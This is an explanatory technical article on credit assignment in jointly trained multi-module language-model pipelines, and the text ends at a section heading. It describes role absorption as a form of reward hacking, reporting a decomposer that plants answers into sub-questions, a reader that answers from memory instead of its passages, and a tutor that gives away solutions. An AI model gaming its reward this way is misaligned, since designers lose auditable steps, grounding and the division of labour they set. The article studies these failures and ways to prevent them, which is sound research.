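# Counterfactual credit for individual modules as a defense against role absorption in AI pipelines

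## AI pipelines trained on one shared reward

In an AI pipeline, several language models work on one task, each doing a job the designer assigned. One model might break a question into parts while another answers them. Engineers call each model a module, while researchers in multi-agent learning call it an agent. Developers can train all the modules together by reinforcement learning. The system attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the score depends only on the pipeline's final output, and every module receives the same score, called the team reward.

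A team reward is easy to compute because a program or grader has to check only the final answer. But it doesn't show which module did which part of the work, so the score can stay high even when a module leaves its own job undone or takes over another module's. Counterfactual credit methods address this by rewarding each module for its own effect on the outcome. This requires estimating how the run would have ended if that module had been absent or had produced something else.

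### Why designers divide a task

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained two small pipelines. One consists of a decomposer and a solver. The decomposer receives a question that takes several facts to answer, along with passages that supply them, and writes a series of simpler sub-questions. The solver answers these in order and returns the final answer. The decomposer has 7 billion parameters and the solver only 0.5 billion, which mirrors the common practice of having an expensive model plan and cheap ones carry out the steps. Several solvers can also work in parallel, and a person can check the reasoning by reading the sub-questions and answers.

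The other pipeline answers yes/no questions from Wikipedia. One module turns the user's question into a search query, a fixed keyword-matching retriever fetches a passage, and a module called the reader is meant to answer from that passage. The reader could often ignore the passage and answer from memory, using facts its parameters absorbed in earlier training. The designer wants the answers to come from the passage because documents can be updated when the world changes, and because some questions concern things the model never learned. Basing answers on a source outside the model is called grounding.

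A planner with a group of workers is the arrangement most familiar from commercial products. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a version in which a lead agent plans the work, hands parts of it to subagents and combines what they return. A code-review system might send one subagent to look for security holes, another to check test coverage and a third to judge style. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take in at once), so the lead agent receives short findings instead of everything the subagents read. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code works this way when it searches a large codebase. In Moonshot AI's much larger *Kimi K2.5* system, a trained planner splits a task among up to 100 subagents over up to 1,500 coordinated steps. The main gain there is speed, because subtasks run in parallel.

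All these benefits depend on the modules doing their separate jobs. If the decomposer works out the answer itself, using a cheap solver saves nothing and no intermediate steps are left to audit.

### How a team reward changes a module

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The rule for assigning these probabilities is the model's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A rollout is one complete run of the pipeline, from the question to a scored answer.

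Let $y_i$ be the text that module $i$ produces in a rollout, $c_i$ everything it had in front of it at the time, and $R$ the team reward. Policy-gradient methods, the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning, move the parameters of module $i$ a small step along

$$g_i = R \,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(y_i \mid c_i).$$

The factor after $R$, called the score function, is the direction to move the parameters to make $y_i$ more probable, and $R$ scales the step. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, correct rollouts make their outputs more likely and wrong ones leave the parameters unchanged. Averaged over many rollouts, the steps follow the gradient of the expected team reward.

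The formula has a separate term for each module because the probability of a whole rollout is the product of the modules' probabilities. The logarithm of that probability is therefore a sum, and when the modules have separate parameters, only one term of the sum depends on $\theta_i$. But the same reward $R$ multiplies every module's term.

Training on raw rewards gives noisy steps. On an easy question nearly every attempt succeeds, so training makes nearly every output more likely, even mediocre ones. Training therefore subtracts a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected reward. The difference $A = R - b$, called the advantage, measures how much better the attempt went than expected. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average step unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the output being judged. This is because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so the score function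 averages to zero, and so does any fixed multiple of it.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm, trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains, takes their average reward as the baseline. The usual form also divides by the spread of the group:

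$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon},$$

where $R_g$ is the reward of attempt $g$, $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since the advantage says only how an answer compares with its siblings, GRPO tends to need many samples per prompt, a point that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses.

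Applying this to a pipeline means comparing whole rollouts instead of single answers. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) used the simplest version in *s³*. They ran eight independent team attempts at each problem, computed one advantage per team, and gave it to every token its members wrote. Cao and colleagues used a similar method, the older REINFORCE algorithm with a group baseline, with four rollouts per question for the decomposer pipeline and eight for the retrieval pipeline.

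### One group of four rollouts

Suppose the question is which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born. The correct answer is the Vistula, which flows through Warsaw. A decomposer and a solver make four attempts:

| What the decomposer wrote | What the solver answered | Team reward | Advantage for both modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In which city was Marie Curie born?" and "Which river flows through that city?" | Warsaw, the Vistula | 1 | +1 |
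| The same two sub-questions | Warsaw, the Danube | 0 | −1 |
| "In which city did Marie Curie work?" and "Which river flows through that city?" | Paris, the Seine | 0 | −1 |
| "The Vistula flows through Warsaw, Marie Curie's birthplace. Which river flows through Warsaw?" | The Vistula | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The one success would have received about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. A rare success thus moves the parameters more than a common one. If all four attempts had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero, and the modules would have learned nothing from the group.

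### The credit-assignment problem

In the attempt that ended with the Danube, the decomposer asked the right sub-questions, but training makes them less likely because the solver got its geography wrong. In the attempt that ended with the Seine, the solver answered both of its questions correctly, but training makes those answers less likely because the decomposer had asked about the wrong city. This is the credit-assignment problem, in which several modules produce one outcome and the outcome alone is not enough to determine which of them were responsible for it.

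The usual defence of the shared reward is that such errors average out, and the mathematics above supports it. Jha and colleagues rely on this defence explicitly. They argue that comparing teams can replace crediting individuals, because training reinforces behaviour that separates successful teams from failed ones, while behaviour common to both cancels out. In the Curie example, good sub-questions will appear in successful rollouts more often than bad ones, so over enough groups the average step favours them.

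*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If the whole attempt receives a single reward, one wrong tool call early on gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), argues that the signal about any single decision becomes harder to separate from noise as runs grow longer. This is an informal observation, without a proof or a rate, but it is hard to see how it could fail in a run of 1,500 steps.

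The last attempt in the table has a different fault, which more data will not fix. The decomposer wrote the answer into the sub-question and the solver copied it. Suppose this trick yields a correct final answer 90% of the time, while honest sub-questions yield one only 60% of the time because the solver is weak. If the decomposer does each half the time, the average reward is 0.75. Relative to that average, planting the answer earns +0.15 and honest decomposition earns −0.15, before any rescaling. More rollouts only make this difference clearer. The gradient is accurate, but it leads the decomposer away from its assigned job because the objective has no term for which module was supposed to do the work. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward on the final answer does not depend on which module performed which computation. Role absorption occurs when a module does work assigned to another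 while the team reward holds or rises.

"Credit assignment" covers two distinct problems. One is noise, which slows learning. The other is a mismatch between what the designer wanted and what the team reward measures, and this mismatch can worsen as learning improves.

### How current systems pay their modules

Judged only on noise, a shared reward now looks fairly good. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists it could hire, all using the same weights. It used a single advantage for every token and did not estimate each agent's contribution. Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compared a shared reward with a simple counterfactual one in a short, structured workflow, and preferred the shared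 reward because the counterfactual one was noisy.

These results concern the score, though, and we can learn little about roles from them. The agents in Jha and colleagues' work have no assigned roles to depart from, since all are copies of one model and can organise themselves as they like. In Avalon-M1, the CEO invents new roles for the specialists for each task. Because these teams invent their own division of labour, they cannot violate it in the way a decomposer can violate one set by a designer.

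Other developers avoid the problem by training only part of the system. Moonshot AI trains the planner of Kimi K2.5 and keeps the subagents frozen. Zarov and colleagues attribute this choice to Moonshot's concern about ambiguous credit and unstable training. Frozen subagents cannot drift from their roles during that training, but they also cannot improve, and the planner can still change.

Zhang's survey of orchestration covers 84 works up to May 2026, of which 51 are labelled by the kind of reward they use. Fifteen of those mix team-level and local rewards, and ten use a shared team reward. Seven reward the planner's decisions about how to organise the work, for example based on whether running subtasks in parallel saved time. Zhang picked the works by hand, so the counts should not be read as shares of the whole field.

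Some methods combine a shared reward with individual ones. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives a planner and each of its workers three rewards: a shared one for the accuracy of the final answer, one for the agent's own marginal contribution (the change in the outcome that its presence causes), and one for using tools properly. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) combines a global reward with a local one for each agent's own task, and finds that the combination beats either reward alone. Dr. MAS, a method covered in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, leaves the rewards unchanged but scales each agent's advantages by that agent's own statistics, which steadies training when agents' typical rewards differ widely.

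Few methods so far are designed specifically to divide credit among several language models. The same survey counts 56 methods whose main contribution is some form of credit assignment, and classifies only four as multi-agent. The underlying ideas come from earlier research on teams of learning agents in games and simulations.

Three of these ideas might keep modules in their roles. A difference reward gives a module the team reward minus what the team would have received with a default in that module's place. A counterfactual baseline keeps the module but compares the result of its actual output with the average result of other outputs it could have produced. Shapley attribution averages a module's marginal contribution over every order in which the modules could have joined the team. All three replace the shared reward with one that depends on the module's own effect, which could plausibly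 reduce the noise in the Danube and Seine attempts. It is less clear that they help with the planted Vistula, since a decomposer that writes down the answer has a very large effect on the outcome. Each method therefore needs to be checked for whether it rewards a module for its own assigned job or for any work that raises the score.

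## What role absorption is and how it is measured

Testing a pipeline for role absorption takes a more exact definition, which starts from a list of the pipeline's jobs, such as finding out where Marie Curie was born and naming the river there. Let $a(k)$ be the module that the designer assigned to job $k$. Let $f_i(k)$ be the share of runs in which module $i$ supplies the result of job $k$ that the final answer depends on. Between an earlier and a later point in training, module $i$ absorbs job $k$ if

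$$i \neq a(k), \qquad f_i^{\text{later}}(k) > f_i^{\text{earlier}}(k), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R^{\text{later}}] \geq \mathbb{E}[R^{\text{earlier}}].$$

Absorption is thus a matter of degree, and it can happen only where a designer has assigned jobs.

Cao and colleagues use a wider term, role drift, for any departure from an assigned role that leaves the final score intact. A module can drift by neglecting its own job without taking on another module's. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, studied teams that had role prompts but no joint training. They turned each message into a vector and measured separately how much of it lay outside the sender's role and how much lay inside the other roles. In a pilot sample the two quantities had a correlation of 0.76, which they interpret as agents moving toward another agent's function and not just away from their own. Some of that correlation is probably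 geometric, because the other roles together cover much of the space outside any one role.

### Neighbouring failures

A free rider is a module that contributes little but still receives the reward. Absorption often creates free riders. For example, when the decomposer includes the answer in what it passes to the solver, the solver only copies it and still gets full credit. But a module can also be a free rider because its job was never needed, in which case no other module has absorbed its role.

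Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a gap between the reward and what the designer wanted. Cao and colleagues regard role drift as the form reward hacking takes in systems with several modules. In familiar cases of reward hacking, the output is bad, as when a program passes its tests by recognising the test inputs. With absorption, the final answer can be correct, so checking it more strictly does not help.

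Shortcut learning is reliance on a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. The channel between the modules makes a planted answer possible, and it works wherever the decomposer can find the answer, without relying on such a pattern. A reader that answers from memory is closer to an ordinary shortcut, because memory works only as long as the facts stay the same.

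The hardest neighbour to separate from absorption is a harmless redivision of labour. Sanyal (2025), in *Modular Jets for Supervised Pipelines*, proved that final error cannot determine how even a very simple pipeline divides its work. In the theorem, the first module multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $H$ to produce a few intermediate numbers, and the second combines them with weights $w$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

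$$w^\top H x = (w^\top Q^{-1})(Q H x),$$

so a first module that computes $QHx$ and a second that uses the weights $w^\top Q^{-1}$ give the same output for every input.

Suppose the first module estimates the value of a plot of land, $l$, and of the building on it, $b$, and the second adds them. With a suitable $Q$, the first module outputs $l+b$ and $b$ instead. The second module's weights change from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, so it now just passes on the first number. The first module has absorbed the addition, and no test on house prices could reveal it. Sanyal also proved that, under mild conditions, the ambiguity disappears once an observer can record the intermediate numbers and how they respond to small changes in the input. A test for absorption therefore has to examine what passes between the modules.

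The change is harmless if the designer divided the work only to get a price, but if a tax office needed the land value by itself, the pipeline no longer provides it.

### Three borderline cases

Whether a planner should solve an easy subtask itself depends on the role it was assigned. Cao and colleagues' decomposer prompt leaves even trivial lookups to the solver. In its example, which asks for the population of the country where Mount Everest is located, the second sub-question should be "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the solver's first answer. The prompt labels "What is the population of Nepal?" as bad. Under a looser assignment, such as "delegate whatever is worth delegating", naming Nepal directly would be good planning. A designer who wants the looser arrangement should write it into the role, because otherwise an increase in $f_i(k)$ could mean either that the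 planner is sensibly handling easy subtasks itself or that the solver is falling out of use.

A reader that answers from memory has drifted, since its job was to answer from the passage. Under the definition above, it has also absorbed the retriever's job of supplying the fact that decides the answer. The absorption is less clear than the drift because the retriever is frozen and still fetches a passage every time, but that passage no longer affects the outcome.

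A verifier whose role is only to accept or reject takes over the solver's job when it rewrites the answer. This may well raise accuracy, especially if the verifier is the stronger model, but no one has checked the new answer. A team can prevent such rewrites by restricting the message format. The reviewer in *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) has output fields for a verdict and for criticism but none for an answer, so accepting forwards the executor's text. However, a format that keeps an agent from stating an answer doesn't keep it from doing the work that leads to one. The paper's planner had a similar format and never stated a final answer in the first round, yet a model acting as judge found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of first rounds.

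### What happened in the decomposer pipeline

Cao and colleagues trained both their pipelines on the final reward alone. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with three random seeds (42, 43 and 44). Each trained module had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights.

| | Decomposer and solver | Query writer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| Models, all Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7B decomposer, 0.5B solver | 3B query writer, 3B reader |
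| Dataset | MuSiQue-Ans | HotpotQA |
| Starting point | Base models | Three epochs of supervised training |
| Test questions | 200 | 176, all yes/no |
| Accuracy at epoch 9 | 0.550 | 0.447 |
| Role-fidelity probe | Sub-questions containing a gold answer | Accuracy after a swap of the evidence |
| Probe before reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Probe at epoch 9 | 0.596 | 0.589 |

A role-fidelity probe tests whether a module still does its assigned job, separately from final accuracy. For the decomposer, the probe is the answer-entity insertion rate, the fraction of its sub-questions that contain the name of a gold answer. In the paper's example, the question is which other county borders the county where Imperial, Texas, is located. The decomposer's first sub-question is where Imperial is, which is fine. But its next two sub-questions name Pecos County, which it had looked up in the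 passages, when they should have used #1 to refer to the first sub-question's answer.

Accuracy rose from about 0.24 to 0.55 during training, while the insertion rate rose from 0.14 to about 0.60. After epoch 4, the insertion rate tripled within a single epoch, and by the end it had grown by a factor of two to five, depending on the seed. When Cao and colleagues removed the passages, accuracy fell to 0.05. The decomposer was therefore looking up answers in the passages, which was the solver's job, rather than recalling them from memory.

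The insertion rate is easy to compute and understand, but it is based on a search for names. Pecos County is an intermediate answer, so a rate of 0.60 means that the decomposer had done at least one of the solver's steps in many questions, not that it had solved 60% of them outright. The probe would also miss an answer given by description, such as "the country whose capital is Kathmandu" for Nepal.

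Role absorption would be even harder to catch if one module passed its answer to the next in code, because a list of gold answers would not detect it. Two 2019 papers describe this possibility in systems where one network selects a few words from a text, meant to explain its classification, and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* describes how the selector could do all the classifying by picking a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a version for beer reviews in which some colour words stand for a positive label and others for a negative one.

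### What happened in the retrieval pipeline

The main probe for the reader replaces its evidence with a passage that implies the opposite answer. For example, the answer to "Are Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in the same state?" is yes, because both are in California. The altered passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that answers from the passage should now say no. Evidence-following accuracy is the share of questions with altered passages on which the reader gives the answer the new passage supports.

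Cao and colleagues report in their main text that this accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.54, against a chance level of 0.506. Their results table gives 0.589, the average of three seeds at epoch 9, and their discussion section uses 0.59. They do not explain the difference, though the figures may come from different checkpoints. With 176 questions, the standard error of a proportion near one half is about 0.04, so 0.54 is indistinguishable from chance and 0.589 is about two standard errors above it. In a separate experiment on training settings, an unregularized run had evidence-following of 0.75 and an accuracy of only 0.34. The effect has the same direction in all of these results, but its size is uncertain.

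Before any training, the base model with the role prompt scored 0.659. Supervised training made the reader much more faithful to its passages, but reinforcement learning then left it less faithful than the base model. This decline was gradual, unlike the decomposer's sudden change. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the retriever, which sometimes fetches a misleading passage, so the reader is often more likely to be right when it answers from memory.

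The chance level of 0.506 is not really a floor. A reader that answered every question from a perfect memory would say yes about the two mountains, and would be wrong on every altered question. Suppose the reader uses memory on a share $m$ of the questions, its memory is right with probability $r$, and it follows the passage the rest of the time. Its score on the probe is then

$$(1-m) + m(1-r) = 1 - mr.$$

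The probe alone can't distinguish a reader that always guesses from one that uses a fairly good memory ($r = 0.8$) on 58% of the questions and reads properly on the others, because either could score 0.54.

In a second probe, Cao and colleagues substituted an unrelated passage, and the trained reader's accuracy dropped from 0.447 to 0.187. (Both numbers can be below one half on yes/no questions because the prompt tells the reader to say when the passages don't support an answer.) The reader lost more than half its accuracy, so it was not ignoring its passages completely. It may check that a passage is on topic and then answer from memory, which would fit both this result and the evidence swap. However, the untrained base model scored 0.205 with unrelated passages, so the 0.187 cannot by itself be attributed to reinforcement learning, and the evidence swap is better proof of drift.

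### Why a weak solver increases the pressure

Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a solver with a fourteenth of the decomposer's parameters. Suppose a question takes $n$ steps and the solver gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others. Honest sub-questions lead to a correct final answer with probability $q^n$. Let $d$ be the probability that planting works, meaning the decomposer finds the right answer and the solver copies it correctly. Planting earns more reward than honest sub-questions whenever $d > q^n$.

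When $d = 0.75$ and a question has two steps, a solver that gets 90% of steps right succeeds 81% of the time, so honest decomposition earns more than planting the answer. A solver that gets 60% of steps right succeeds only 36% of the time, and planting the answer more than doubles the reward. With three steps, even the 90% solver succeeds only 73% of the time, just below the 75% from planting. The decomposer's prompt asks for two to four sub-questions, so small weaknesses in the solver can compound.

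The same simple model suggests why the change could be so sudden. Let $p$ be the probability of planting an answer, and let training adjust its log-odds $\theta$. The gradient is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(d - q^n).$$

A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by another factor of $p(1-p)$, so $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.5$ that is about four times as fast as at $p = 0.14$. The trick spreads slowly while it is rare and then speeds up, because training can reinforce only what the module has tried. The measured weight changes are consistent with this. Consecutive updates to the decomposer pointed in increasingly similar directions until about epoch 4 or 5, when the insertion rate rose sharply. But Cao and colleagues did not train a pipeline with a stronger solver, so the claim that the solver's weakness drives the absorption remains an untested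 argument.

Research on AI tutors provides some independent evidence that training can reward a model for taking over a weaker partner's work. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7B tutor to help a frozen student model with mathematics problems that the student usually got wrong. In one version, the reward was how often the student solved the problem after the conversation. Training raised the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution from 29.3% to 89.5%, according to a separate judge model, and raised the student's improvement in solve rate from 11.3 to 36.2 percentage points.

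The follow-up *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test so that the tutor gained nothing by giving away the solution. The student had to solve a new variant of the problem without seeing anything the tutor had written. Without a penalty for telling, the trained tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. The tutor lost nothing by doing this either, so training did not discourage it. A credit method that only removes the benefit of absorption might leave it in place for the same reason.

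### Earlier instances

Modules were losing their intended functions well before anyone built pipelines out of chat models. Neural module networks, introduced in 2016, answer a question by running a small program made of trainable parts. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black", for example, a *find* module marks the dogs in an image, a *filter* module keeps the black ones, and a *count* module counts each set. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did these jobs by comparing their outputs with the correct boxes, which experts drew for 536 examples.

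Training on the final answer alone gave 71.2% accuracy, but the intermediate outputs were mostly wrong. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of marked objects that were correct with the share of correct objects that were marked, was 0.11 out of a possible 0.89. This happened because a powerful count module with access to the image features could find and filter objects itself, so the modules before it received little useful training signal. A simpler count module, extra training for *find* and *filter*, and a restriction on which words each module could use raised the score to 0.47 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Neither the program nor the final answers had revealed the problem. This is probably the closest precursor to the decomposer result, and it shows that absorption can occur without reinforcement learning or language models that can write to each other.

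In retrieval-augmented generation, where a model is given fetched documents when it writes an answer, the problem appeared in the first experiments. *Appendices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* describes a "retrieval collapse" on tasks such as story writing. The retriever learned to fetch the same documents for every input, the generator learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than a generator without retrieval. The retriever failed first in this case, so it was reasonable for the generator to ignore it. Cao and colleagues kept their retriever frozen, so it could not fail in this way, but the reader model still came to rely on it less.

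Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, ran an early version of the random-passage probe on their own system, which had reached the top of a public leaderboard. Replacing its retrieved passages with random ones lowered its score for overlap with reference answers only slightly, from 24.42 to 24.20, and human raters had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. One cause was that at least 81% of the validation questions were paraphrases of training questions, so the generator could answer them without retrieval. The probe measures a module's contribution on a particular test set, and the same retriever might have mattered a great deal on questions that were new to the generator.

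### Whether it matters if the answers are right

There is a reasonable case for leaving absorption alone if only accuracy matters. Yang and colleagues compared teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer with teams of three agents that had no roles. All three agents gave their own final answer in at least 85% of first rounds without roles, and in at most 12% with them. Although the division of labour had largely vanished without roles, accuracy on the first submitted answer did not fall for any of the three models tested, and it rose by five points for one.

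The teams without roles also did better at correcting mistakes when an outside evaluator told them they were wrong. With the model gemma-4 on competition mathematics, they eventually got 92.1% of problems right, against 84.6% for the teams with roles. Much of that difference seems to come from the reviewer's veto, because the reviewer often refused to submit an answer and the team then got no feedback from the evaluator. When Yang and colleagues kept the roles but submitted an answer in every round, the team later solved 61.3% of the problems it had initially got wrong, up from 19.8%. All three agents in each team were the same model, so moving work between them could not overload a weak agent or waste an expensive one. The result is good evidence that roles don't raise accuracy by themselves, but we can infer little from it about a 7B decomposer doing the work of a 0.5B solver.

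The opposing case rests partly on properties other than accuracy. The evidence swap gives some idea of what happens when the documents change and the reader's memory doesn't. Going by the table's figures, the drifted reader gave the new answer only 59% of the time. The case also rests on accuracy on tasks unlike those in training. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes a decomposer that sets subgoals for a second model, which writes programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. When the decomposer learned only from the second model's success, between 2% and 9% of its subgoals were correct, compared with 75–80% when it also learned from correct examples. The second model could still recover part of the programs on the training tasks, but the pair solved fewer than 20% of new tasks. This result comes from a single run.

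Subramanian and colleagues tested generalization directly and found mixed results. On text questions, supervising the modules' outputs raised the score on unfamiliar operations from 32.3 to 78.3. On images, the least faithful network tended to generalize best. Keeping modules in their roles therefore does not guarantee robustness, and a designer who expects that benefit should test for it.

Absorption matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because it changes what the pipeline should be compared with. If the decomposer is finding the answers itself, the right comparison is that same decomposer answering the question directly, which requires no solver and avoids copying errors. The trained pipeline scored 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the untrained one, but 86% of that gain disappeared when Cao and colleagues penalized departures from the role. This suggests that most of the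 gain came from the larger model's ability to read the passages, not from the two modules learning to work together.

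## Difference rewards: the outcome minus the outcome without the module

To write the difference reward as a formula, let $z$ stand for everything the modules did in a rollout, $z_i$ for module $i$'s part of it and $z_{-i}$ for the rest. If $G(z)$ is the team reward and $c_i$ is the default that stands in for module $i$, the module receives

$$D_i(z) = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i}).$$

The default can be an empty message, a stock output or whatever the pipeline would do without the module. For the decomposer in the Marie Curie example, a natural default is to give the solver the original question. If the solver can answer that question alone, sub-questions that also lead to the right answer earn the decomposer 1 − 1 = 0. If the solver would fail alone, the same sub-questions earn 1 − 0 = 1. Sub-questions that mislead a solver that would have been right earn 0 − 1 = −1.

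If the solver fails without the decomposer, the attempt that ended with the Danube, where the decomposer produced good sub-questions but the solver answered incorrectly, earns 0 − 0 = 0, the same as under the shared reward. The attempt with the planted Vistula earns 1, the same as an attempt in which honest sub-questions worked. The difference reward does distinguish a useful decomposer from a superfluous one, which the shared reward cannot.

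### Two conditions for a private reward

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed difference rewards at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s. They intended them for systems with too many parts for one central controller, such as communication networks and constellations of satellites, where each part would learn by reinforcement. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) ask which rewards make the whole system do well if every learner becomes good at earning its own. Their "wonderful life utility" is the difference reward with a fixed default. It is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

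A private reward has to meet two conditions to be useful. It should never pay a module for something that hurts the team, and the module should be able to learn from it. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, make both conditions precise. They call a system factored if each module's private reward $g_i$ ranks its options in the same order as the team reward does, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed:

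$$g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \geq g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) \iff G(z_i, z_{-i}) \geq G(z_i', z_{-i}).$$

Difference rewards satisfy this condition because the subtracted term is the same for both options and cancels:

$$\begin{aligned} D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) - D_i(z_i', z_{-i}) &= [G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})] - [G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})] \\ &= G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(z_i', z_{-i}). \end{aligned}$$

The definition requires only that the two rewards rank a module's options in the same order. The proof also shows that the gap between any two options is the same under both rewards, so a decomposer gains exactly as much by planting an answer under a difference reward as under the team reward.

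Factoredness covers changes to only one module at a time. If every module is doing the best it can given the others, no single module can improve the team reward, but two modules changing together might. The condition is also easy to meet, since the team reward itself is trivially factored. A difference reward is therefore worth the extra computation only if it is easier to learn from.

Wolpert and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call learnability. It is the sensitivity of a module's reward to its own action, divided by the sensitivity of that reward to everyone else's:

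$$\lambda_i(g_i) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{z_i} g_i \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{z_{-i}} g_i \rVert}.$$

*Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains that the team reward and the difference reward have the same numerator because the subtracted term does not depend on module $i$'s action. Their denominators can differ greatly. Suppose the team reward is a sum of separate contributions, $G = \sum_j u_j(z_j)$. The other modules' contributions appear in both terms of the difference reward and cancel, leaving $u_i(z_i) - u_i(c_i)$, which depends only on module $i$'s action, however large the team is.

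If the modules form a strict chain, where every module is necessary, removing any one of them gives a score of zero. The subtracted term is then zero, so the difference reward equals the team reward and learnability does not improve. Most AI pipelines fall between a strict chain and a sum, where the modules' contributions simply add up. How much a difference reward helps depends largely on how well the pipeline performs without the module.

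### The bar experiment

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem, in which a bar is enjoyable only when it is neither empty nor packed. In their simulation, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights every week. A night with $x$ visitors adds $xe^{-x/6}$ to the team reward, which peaks at six visitors and is close to zero for a large crowd. Putting six visitors on every night would take only 42 agents, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which then adds almost nothing to the reward.

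Each agent keeps an estimate of what every night pays, adjusts it after each visit, and tends to choose the nights with the highest estimates. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards over 50 runs, with the same learning settings for each:

| Reward for each agent | Team reward in a typical run at week 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Difference reward, with staying at home as the default | 13.05 |
| The team reward | 6.01 |
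| An equal share of the reward for the night attended | 3.25 |

Equal shares are not factored. An agent on the packed night gets almost nothing, while moving to a night with six others would earn it a share of $e^{-7/6}$, or about 0.31. Agents therefore keep moving until each night has about 24 visitors and all seven are overcrowded. Under the difference reward, the same move earns $7e^{-7/6} - 6e^{-1}$, or about −0.03, because the newcomer makes a good night slightly worse. Staying on the packed night earns practically zero, which is better, so 132 agents stay there.

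The team reward is also factored, so its lower score comes from its lower learnability. It depends on the choices of 167 other agents across seven nights, while an agent's difference reward depends only on attendance on its own night. Wolpert and colleagues calculate that this makes the difference reward's learnability about 11 times higher. Agents given the team reward did reach the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents given the difference reward. When only one night of the week counted, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long.

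These ratios come from experiments with many agents. In the same experiments, the team reward worked well with few agents and got worse as the number grew. A pipeline of two modules is at the small end of that range, so giving a decomposer and a solver difference rewards is unlikely to produce a thirtyfold gain.

### When other modules react

The proof of factoredness assumes that the subtracted term does not depend on what module $i$ did. This assumption can fail when other modules respond to module $i$'s action. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer) illustrates the problem with a modified bar simulation in which each "leader" has two "followers" who always attend on the leader's night, and the team reward depends on the nights that all three attend. The difference reward removes the leader from the calculation but keeps the followers on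 the night the leader chose.

Suppose Monday earns the team 1 with the leader and 0 with only the followers, while Tuesday earns 10 either way. The leader's difference reward is 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, so the leader learns to choose Monday, although Tuesday earns the team ten times as much. Wolpert and colleagues chose the rewards in their test so that leaders who maximized their difference rewards drove the team to its worst possible result. They then had the program group agents in threes when their choices were strongly correlated, and calculate difference rewards by removing the whole group. The team reward quickly rose to its maximum.

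In a pipeline, the solver is a follower because its answers depend on the sub-questions it receives. Deleting the decomposer's sub-questions but keeping the solver's answers to them would be a mistake, since the decomposer still influenced those answers. The pipeline has to run again from the point where the default replaces the sub-questions. With language models, this means every later module has to generate new text.

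### Which default to use

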